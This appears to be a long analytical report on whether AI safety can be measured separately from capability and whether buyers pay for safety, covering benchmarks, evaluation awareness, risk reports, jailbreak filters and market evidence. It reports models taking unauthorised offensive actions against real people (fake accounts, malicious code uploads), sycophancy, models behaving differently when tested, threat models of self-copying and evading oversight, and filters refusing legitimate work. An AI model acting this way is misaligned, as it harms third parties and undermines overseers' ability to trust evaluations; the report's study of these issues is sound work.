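About half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely, so capability gains on them can be presented as safety progress, a practice called safetywashing. Google DeepMind had reported results on one bias test, BBQ Disambiguated, as a safety measure. But the test had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and its designers had presented it only as a comparison for a different test.

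The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Suppose one model always says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while another always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. A common measure called the Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term, which in this case is the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong:

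- more accurate model: 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- less accurate model: 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

A more accurate model gets a better (lower) Brier score even if it is no better calibrated, although the score is used to measure calibration. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that contains only the calibration error.

A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. But larger models may improve anyway, so Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will remain as models grow. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured nothing would have one too. The strong negative result for WMDP was almost inevitable because the benchmark consists of questions about dangerous subjects, and a model that knows more about everything will know more about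 those.

The correlations are rough because they come from only 26 models. The true correlation for Discrim-Eval could plausibly be anywhere from about −6% to 64%, so it isn't clear that the benchmark is independent of capability. A correlation between models also doesn't show what causes it, since companies that could afford bigger models could probably also afford more safety training.

All of those models are now obsolete, but the method led to better benchmarks. In 2025 Ren and another group of colleagues introduced MASK, which separates honesty from accuracy. Researchers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. A model that states a false belief loses marks for accuracy but not for honesty. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. So, at least for honesty under pressure, researchers can design a safety test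 whose scores don't simply rise with capability.

Most benchmarks get less care. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that few rigorously measured what they were supposed to measure. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. The problem therefore affects capability benchmarks too, but customers can also judge capability through their own trials.

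### Models that notice the test

Even a well-designed benchmark may mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic tries to measure this evaluation awareness in its automated audits. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness influenced a real choice. According to cheema, the share of transcripts scoring at least 6 rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

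cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That makes the audit results hard to use. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and the model never misbehaves in the 43% where it acts on the belief that it is in a test. The rate in the other 57% is then 1%/0.57, or about 1.75%. That would be an easy correction to make if the model noticed tests at random. But if it notices mainly the scenarios that offer a serious temptation, the audit contains almost no information about the behaviour that matters most, and no correction can supply it.

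The incident with the fake accounts is the most closely studied example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It deliberately left internet access on, and the developers' usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's count that a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was the model in nine of those 10, out of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and used the fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026), but no harm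 resulted.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. If it truly believed that, its conduct might reveal little about how it would treat people it knew to be real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation and questioned the model about it. They found that its reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less prominently.

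Anthropic found much the same in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

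Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether attacks fell because of better training or because the models were more aware of being tested.

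### Less time to look

Outside testers could help resolve such disagreements, but they are short of time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a new model before its release. They often share one connection to it with other testing groups and soon reach a usage limit. Even 20,000 trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about one in 6,700.

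Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a test of whether models could find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because AI companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Giving testers more time before release wouldn't solve everything. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organisation, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before testers brought in just ahead of the launch have seen it.

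Capability tests have problems too. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, described "a crisis in benchmarking" because a test stops being useful when every model scores 95%. Small improvements near the top are hard to see, and a high score may show only that a company trained its model on the test.

### Arguing for a risk level

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 doesn't try to give a model's alignment a score. It breaks the risk into parts and argues about the size of each one. For a given kind of misalignment,

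expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic applies this separately to known misalignment, hidden misalignment that would appear in many situations, and hidden misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. It considers eight routes to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging safety research, leaving weaknesses in software for a later model to use, or copying itself out of the company's systems. It gives each part of the argument a verbal rating, such as "low" or "somewhat unlikely".

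Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises the company for disclosing so much, including some alarming things it could have kept secret. But he points out that the equation is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure its inputs. Anthropic also accepts that many of its other claims depend on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at deliberately evading oversight.

Misjudging a model's ability to evade oversight can greatly distort an estimate of expected harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden fault could do $1 trillion of damage, has a 1% chance of existing, and would get past the safeguards 10% of the time. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the model is good at evading oversight, the fault is more likely to have gone unnoticed and more likely to get past the safeguards. Raising those two probabilities to 5% and 80% increases the expected harm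 to $40 billion, 40 times the original estimate.

Anthropic's evidence for the claim is that models do badly on tests of skills such as concealing their actions, or reasoning without writing their thoughts down. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with those skills might hide them in a test. Evidence from the models' internal activity reassures him somewhat. He is more sceptical of the argument that monitoring would have caught a serious problem. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by its own models only when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure.

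The report's overall rating is difficult to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating, and raised the rating because of uncertainty. The change could mean that the models had become more dangerous, that Anthropic had become less sure of its methods, or both.

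Anthropic has also had trouble measuring capability. It said it was less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements. This weakens the usual contrast between measurable capability and unmeasurable safety for the most advanced models. Customers can still tell whether a model does their work well, but a developer may not know how close its best model is to having a dangerous ability.

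METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the section on AI systems automating research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response. For the August report, METR received a private version and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So two groups of specialists with unusually good access agreed about the level of risk but differed on whether the models had crossed the threshold.

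METR's reviewers had much less information for the section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they have to take the underlying results on trust.

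One advantage of a written argument over a score is that it can include failures no benchmark would detect. The same report disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons hadn't been running on about 133 million conversations with its contractors. Tests of the filters could have produced excellent results throughout that time.

### Where measurement works

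The best evidence that safety can be measured separately from capability comes from safeguards that a developer can switch on and off. The model's capability stays the same, so any change in the results must come from the safeguard.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured a safety gain separately from capability in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They tested filters that check a model's inputs and outputs by attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Without the filters, 86% of the prompts succeeded, and with them 4.4% did. The filters raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only about 0.4 percentage points. This is a large safety gain, and the researchers measured it as precisely as others measure coding skill.

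Anthropic also paid people to attack the filters. It offered up to $15,000 in a bug bounty on an earlier version, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic put the newer version online for a public challenge in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels within a week, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

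Automated attacks and bounties therefore measure different things. The automated test is cheap and repeatable, which makes it useful for comparing two versions of a filter, but a success rate of 4.4% gave little idea of how long the filter would hold up against determined people. The bounty came closer to measuring the time and money a real attacker would need. However, its result depends on who takes part and how much they could earn elsewhere, so a prize may go unclaimed only because it is too small. Neither method shows whether a model has aims of its own, because both test what outsiders can make it do.

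A mathematical proof covers every case within its terms, so it doesn't rely on the statistics of rare failures. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Similar earlier work on seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, something three million clean trials could not establish.

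However, the proofs are about ordinary software, and each covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Nobody has defined deception or helping a terrorist as exactly as a memory error can be defined, so there is nothing equivalent to prove about a language model. Proofs can still make the systems around a model safer, for example by showing that the software meant to contain it has no flaw of a particular kind. But this safety progress is hard to separate from capability, because a more capable model made the proofs practical.

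### A test that would settle it

For everyday failures, the question could be settled by testing whether safety scores predict such failures better than capability scores alone. Several developers would publish both scores before releasing their models. An independent body would then count how often each model leaked files, deleted data or obeyed an attacker, per million real tasks. If models with better safety scores failed less often than equally capable rivals, the scores would be measuring safety rather than just capability.

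Real use could supply the trials that testers can't afford. A model that handles ten million tasks a day would complete the 12 million needed for the earlier comparison in just over a day. Finding the failures would be harder because many go unreported, but Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that a developer can search on that scale. The independent body would also have to allow for customers who give their riskiest work to the model they trust most.

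Measuring hidden misalignment needs a different experiment. Researchers could weaken the internal signals by which a model recognises a test, rerun the same scenarios and compare the results. If models from several companies behaved just as well across many scenarios, people would have much better grounds for believing audits. If a model behaved worse, the size of the change would be the estimate that cheema wants Anthropic to publish. The researchers would have to check that they hadn't damaged the model's judgement in other ways, for example by testing whether its ordinary work also got worse.

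Neither experiment could measure the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody can collect a sample of catastrophes. A developer can test whether a model can take steps that might lead to one, such as copying itself to an outside computer, but it has to rely on argument for what it can't test.

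## Do buyers choose and pay for safety?

Buyers can reward safety without measuring it exactly. A bank that only suspects that a model leaks files can refuse it, keep it away from sensitive work or pay more for a competing model. Surveys suggest that buyers worry a lot about such risks, but they can say so without giving anything up. How buyers act is better evidence, although they usually choose a model for several reasons at once.

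### What buyers say

Companies often name reliability and data protection as their biggest worries about AI. In a Futurum Group survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, 55% named reliability and hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a top challenge in adopting AI, and 53% named privacy and security (*Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*). But their leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). These figures need some caution because Futurum works for technology companies and a language model wrote the article without an editor's review. In an older survey by 451 Research, described by S&P Global (2025), data privacy and security risks ranked first.

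A buyer who calls security an obstacle to using AI might pay for better security, but might also just use AI for less important work. In 2025 the research firm Gartner surveyed 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. According to CIO Dive, fewer than 20% believed their supplier could protect them adequately against hallucinations. Yet 75% were already testing or using AI agents of some kind, while only 15% were testing, using or considering agents that worked without human oversight. Many buyers seem to deal with an unreliable product by supervising it, which may be cheaper than looking for a safer one.

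Doubt also changes how companies buy. In a survey that CMOtech UK reported in July 2026, 61% of respondents were unsure which AI products were credible. Respondents said that when claims were hard to verify, decisions took longer (46%), larger or more established suppliers benefited (37%), and deals collapsed (16%). Akerlof's theory predicts the reliance on brands and the lost sales. But buyers who prefer famous suppliers don't necessarily choose safe ones, and a small developer with an excellent safety record could lose business as a result.

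张 (2026), in *AI越来越聪明，大模型却要为安全买单了*, reports that 8% of companies' requests for proposals for AI, the documents in which buyers describe what they need and invite bids, now ask suppliers for a red-team report, up from 1.6% a year earlier. 张, who writes for the Chinese business site Huxiu, took the figure from a July 2026 episode of the podcast B2B SaaS Talks, which attributed it to a quick Gartner survey. Gartner doesn't appear to have published the survey, so outsiders can't check how many companies Gartner surveyed or how it worded the question. Schmidt and Xu (2026), in *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone for the New Vendor AI Red Team*, a Gartner note from the day after the podcast, advise suppliers to adopt automated red-teaming, but the note's summary doesn't include the figure.

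In a survey of 125 companies, a rise from 1.6% to 8% would mean ten companies instead of two. Even if the figure is accurate, buyers don't ask for a report in 92% of requests, and some who do may only want it for their files, as they might want a certificate. 张 also quotes an employee of a Chinese AI developer who says customers commonly delay contracts, demand another evaluation or go elsewhere because of safety. But 张 found no public evidence that any developer has used safety to charge more or win renewals.

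### What people say they would pay

Experiments can put a price on a worry. The researchers behind *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked people to choose between AI subscription plans. They randomly varied the monthly price and three unwelcome features: human review of conversations, use of conversations for training, and sponsored answers. They modelled the appeal of a plan as

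U = β₁ × Review + β₂ × Train + β₃ × Ads + β₄ × Price + ε

Review, Train and Ads are 1 if the plan has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is the weight people give to a feature or to a dollar of price, and ε covers everything else that affects the choice. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of a dollar gives the discount that would offset that feature. For example, if each extra dollar lowered a plan's appeal by 0.05 and human review lowered it by 0.56, people would accept review for a discount of 0.56/0.05, or $11.20 a month.

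Researchers asked people to choose between hypothetical chatbot plans and estimated that they would pay $11.20 a month for human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices. The three amounts total $20.63, slightly more than the $20 OpenAI charged for its first paid ChatGPT plan, which seems a lot for people who can use a chatbot for free. People tend to be more generous in hypothetical choices than when spending their own money, so the order of the three features is more believable than the amounts.

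*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separates whether people would pay for an AI agent from how much they would pay. Each step up in trust multiplied the odds of being willing to pay monthly by 1.52, so if half of the people at one level of trust would pay, about 60% would at the next. Among those willing to pay, trust didn't significantly predict the amount. A developer that earns trust might therefore gain customers without being able to charge each of them more. But people who trust AI may simply be keener on it, in which case making an agent safer might not have the same effect.

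These prices are all for things that affect the subscriber, so they don't show what people would pay for a model that refuses to help someone else commit fraud.

### Thirty days of customer data

The clearest evidence from actual purchases comes from a dispute over a safeguard that was meant to protect people other than the customers, but conflicted with the customers' privacy. Many businesses use AI under zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models and began keeping the data for 30 days.

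Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Keeping records of requests could reveal this pattern, which a filter that checks each request separately can't recognise. The records could also help Anthropic notice when someone had stolen a customer's password, but much of the benefit would go to strangers who might otherwise become victims of a cyberattack.

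Customers had to let Anthropic hold their confidential material. By default, no Anthropic employee could read it, and the company logged every review of flagged material. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reports that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

Businesses objected almost immediately. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that by 10 June Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), a consultant says many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that more companies had cut back their use or demanded guarantees. The table uses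 details from 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, a Chinese account of that article.

| Customer | What it stopped or ruled out | What it still allowed or used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir, a data-analysis company | Offering Fable to its own customers | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with zero retention |
| Nvidia | Fable for core work such as monitoring its supply chain | Its own Nemotron models; Fable for open-source software |
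| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm | Fable for work on proprietary security software | Not reported |
| A large US utility | A test of Fable on core power infrastructure | Anthropic's products in finance and human resources |
| Novo Nordisk, a drug maker | Entering proprietary data into Claude | Claude for public and general material |

Most of these companies kept Anthropic as a supplier but gave it less sensitive work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that, besides leaks, some feared that developers would train models on their intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data by default, although both collect metadata about how customers use their services.

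Several of the objectors had something to gain from such fears. Nvidia develops its own models, and Microsoft competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned businesses that they were paying for AI twice, once with money and again with their knowledge. According to 李, Microsoft has offered one of OpenAI's large customers an AI system that runs entirely on private servers and would cost millions of dollars over several years. If the customer accepts, it will pay a measurable price for control of its data, though that price also covers the AI itself.

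OpenAI used the dispute to compete for customers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) promised to continue zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated checks look for patterns across related requests, using data that the customer stores or encrypts with its own keys. If the checks find a risk, OpenAI learns the kind of activity and its severity but can't read the content.

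On 1 September Anthropic announced something similar. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and send warnings to the customer's staff. More than 100 customers helped to develop it, and Anthropic consulted every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who store their own data pay their cloud provider for storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes Anthropic as saying it was responding to feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards".

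Customers persuaded one leading developer to change its terms within three months, and gave its main rival a reason to build a competing product. This is strong evidence that businesses act to protect their own data, but it doesn't show that they would pay more for the protection, because Anthropic didn't charge for it.

The result is mixed for outsiders. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without data retention until the new system was ready, and extended that offer to Fable 5.2, released in November, for customers' internal business applications. By the company's own reasoning, it can't see attacks that are spread across those customers' requests in the meantime. The danger may be small, since attackers are unlikely to work through a bank's internal software. If the new systems work as described, competition will have led two developers to build monitoring that protects outsiders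 without exposing customers' secrets, a little like Amodei's race to the top. But the customer's own staff handle Anthropic's warnings, and they may act more slowly when the likely victim is someone else.

### The model that flattered its users

Consumers can reward a model for behaviour that is bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update.

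The new version flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Users posted examples online, often to mock it. OpenAI began to withdraw the version on 28 April, three days after its release.

The ratings missed the fault that the complaints exposed, because a person who rates one answer may enjoy a compliment and not realise until much later that the model praises every idea. Once people compared examples, the fault became obvious and embarrassing. Publicity led to a correction far faster than lost subscriptions could have, but it worked because anyone could recognise the problem from a few screenshots. It would work less well for a model that gave subtly bad advice on medicines.

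Users also objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. So many people complained that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. They may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or writing style more than its flattery. Still, some consumers wanted to keep paying for a model that OpenAI considered more sycophantic.

### Cheap models with known weaknesses

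Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models, which they can download, adapt and run themselves. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report calling the models' spread a security risk (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Its examples of users include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs acknowledged that the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

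In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

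The jailbreaks mainly endanger outsiders, so it isn't surprising that customers tolerate them. It is harder to explain why customers tolerate hijacked agents, because an attacker who takes over a company's agent can steal that company's passwords. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that, despite this finding, DeepSeek's models passed Google's in July 2026 to become the second most used by volume on a service run by the software company Vercel. Developers can switch easily between models on that service, so DeepSeek's rise suggests that businesses don't always pay for their own protection.

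Some buyers have good reasons for this choice. A company that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have to send its files to any developer, so it may accept a greater risk of hijacking in return for more privacy. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the advisory firm Optiv, told Forlini that these companies are "trading control for responsibility". Price probably explains more of the traffic on Vercel's service than privacy does, because that traffic normally goes to models on other companies' servers.

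Other buyers may add their own filters or use the models only for tasks such as sorting product reviews, where a hijacked agent could do little damage. The tests covered models from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. A list of companies that use Chinese models doesn't show whether those companies ignore the risk. Researchers would need to know what work the companies give the models and whether that work changed after the government published its results.

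### Consumers and the Pentagon

The best candidate for an example of consumers rewarding a company for protecting other people came in early 2026. Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the US military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk and barring it from government contracts, and Anthropic sued, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

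OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Almost four times as many Americans removed the ChatGPT app on 28 February as on the day before, and downloads of Claude rose 51%, according to estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in TechCrunch's *ChatGPT uninstalls surged by 295% after DoD deal* (2026). Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

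The timing strongly suggests that the dispute caused the surge, but not that people were choosing a safer product. Claude hadn't changed. Some people probably wanted to protest against the government, and others may have heard of Claude for the first time, only weeks after Anthropic had advertised it during the Super Bowl. The app was also free to download. A better test would compare the share of new users still paying for Claude six months later with the share among people who joined just before the dispute.

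Still, the reaction shows that consumers can respond to a simple, well-publicised safety decision even when it mainly affects others. They could understand a refusal to take part in mass surveillance without reading a system card, but few could compare two developers' tests for biological weapons that way.

The Pentagon used its purchasing power against the same limits. The Next Web reports that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, now operate on its classified networks. Yet the National Security Agency will probably keep using Claude. According to The Decoder, intelligence agencies don't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Anthropic's Mythos runs on older ones. A nearly finished contract would bar the model from processing Americans' data and reportedly leaves out the demand for "any lawful use" that had ended earlier talks.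 Anthropic could insist on these terms because the agency had few alternatives, whereas a developer whose model was easier to replace might have had to give up either its limits or the sale.

### Anthropic's high prices

Anthropic charges more than most rivals and still wins a large share of spending, which might suggest that customers pay extra for its reputation for safety. On Vercel's service it received 65.1% of the money in July 2026 for 30% of the tokens. Its average price compared with everyone else's was therefore

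(65.1 / 30) / (34.9 / 70) ≈ 4.4

TechRadar reports that Anthropic's price was 4.4 times the average across all AI developers. The shares imply that it was about 2.2 times the average, because the average includes Anthropic's own expensive tokens. Either way, Vercel's users pay much more for Anthropic's models, though they aren't typical of all AI customers.

Anthropic's models are also among the most capable, which makes it hard to tell how much customers are paying for safety. Suppose Anthropic charges $10 for work that a less safe and less capable rival does for $4. Customers could be paying the extra $6 for capability, safety or both. It would help to have a third developer whose model was as capable as Anthropic's but only as safe as the rival's. If that developer could charge $8, customers would be paying $4 of the difference for capability and $2 for safety. If it could charge $10,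 they would be paying nothing for safety.

Fable and Mythos are the closest example of two models that differ only in their safeguards, since Fable is Mythos with extra ones. But Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, so we can't learn how much buyers value the safeguards by seeing which model they choose at different prices. If buyers could choose freely, many would probably pay more for Mythos, because Fable's filters sometimes block legitimate work.

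Customers are also less willing to pay for the best model than Anthropic's share of spending suggests. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, discusses billing data from 70,000 companies that use Ramp's credit cards. In July 2026 they spent 3.5 times as much on Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, which cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The price probably deterred some of them, but the data-retention rule may have too, and Fable had only recently returned after the government's restriction. Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so the dispute over customer data didn't stop the company from growing.

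In September Anthropic left Fable 5.1's basic price unchanged but cut by 75% the charge for reusing text the model had already processed. It announced new data safeguards the same day. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that developers can no longer rely on a more intelligent model alone and must also address customers' concerns. But if Fable's sales rose afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether customers cared about the lower charge, the better model or the data safeguards.

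A developer could test whether customers will pay for safety by changing one thing at a time. Anthropic's data safeguards would suit this experiment because the company says its optional privacy controls don't affect the model's behaviour. It could offer them to randomly chosen groups of customers for free, for 2% of their bill, or for 5%. If 60% of customers took them for free and 40% took them at the 5% price, at least 40% valued the protection at 5% of their bill or more. Customers might resent paying for something that others got for free, so a developer would have to run the trial before announcing a standard price.

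Safeguards that protect people other than the customer need a different test, because selling some customers a model that helps terrorists would be indefensible. Researchers could show business buyers descriptions of equally capable models, randomly vary the prices and misuse test results, and ask the buyers to choose. The choices would be hypothetical, as in the consumer experiment, but they would separate the effect of safety from that of capability. Researchers could also track whether customers respond to real incidents by moving their spending from the developer responsible to an equally capable rival.

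### Whose safety buyers choose

The table sorts the evidence by who benefits from the protection. It lists customers' data and the reliability of their operations separately because buyers treat them differently.

| What the safety protects | Do buyers choose it? | Do they pay extra for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's data | Yes. Large companies restricted Fable until they had more control | Consumers say they would. Businesses got the new protection free |
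| The customer's operations | Sometimes. Buyers worry about reliability, but many use models that are easier to hijack | Unclear, because reliable models are usually more capable too |
| Identifiable outsiders | Rarely. Some consumers did so after the Pentagon dispute | No good evidence |
| The public | No clear case | No good evidence |

The evidence supports the expectation that buyers care most about protecting themselves, but it is much stronger for risks to their data than for risks to their operations. A company's lawyers can see in a contract that a developer will keep the company's files for 30 days, but they can't see how often an attacker will take over its agents. Businesses therefore seem to act on dangers to themselves that they can recognise before buying, and to be less careful about other dangers.

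Buyers also tend to treat safety as a condition of doing business. A bank that can't legally let an outside company keep its records won't do so at any discount. If two suppliers both meet its requirements, it can choose the cheaper or more capable one. A developer selling to such buyers has a strong reason to meet their standard but little reason to exceed it.

The lack of evidence that customers will pay for the public's safety is only weak evidence that they wouldn't. Developers rarely offer them two equally good models that differ only in the risk of catastrophe, and customers couldn't check the difference if they did. So nobody has yet seen how many would pay more for the safer model. Complaints about Anthropic's biological filters aren't a fair test either, because a biologist whose harmless question gets blocked might gladly pay for a filter that blocked only dangerous ones.

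## Do AI companies underinvest in safety, and in which kinds?

Developers may spend money on the public's safety even if customers won't pay for it, because they fear regulation or because their staff care about it. It is hard to say whether they spend too little, because they publish few figures and the right amount depends on how dangerous AI is and how far safety research would reduce the danger.

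### What Anthropic's 6% leaves out

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of its research compute, the computing power it spends on developing AI, between 13 and 20 July 2026. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), the company tracks compute partly because it is one of the easiest parts of AI research for outsiders to verify.

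Anthropic considers 6% a conservative estimate. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the figure excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs safety filters. It therefore misses some safety work that customers probably want, such as making agents more reliable, and some that mainly protects outsiders, such as filters against biological weapons.

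Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a leading model. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them work on safety, and each safety researcher uses a quarter as much compute as each of the others. Safety work then accounts for 20% of the researchers but only 200/(200 + 800 × 4), or about 6%, of the compute. Safety's share in a single week may also be unusual, since a large training run would shrink it even if safety researchers used as many chips as before.

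A developer can also make its safety share look bigger by counting more of its work as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say they think the boundary between capability research and other work is too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as something else. Outside auditors could check the figures, as Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

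Developers seldom publish separate figures for safety staff or budgets, but outsiders can count their papers. The LessWrong forum post *how much of ai labs research is safety* found a clear decline in safety's share of Anthropic's published research. It suggests that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on work from around 2023. However, the share may have fallen only because Anthropic is publishing more about its products. Counting papers could also overstate safety's share of all research, because developers have commercial reasons to keep their capability research secret.

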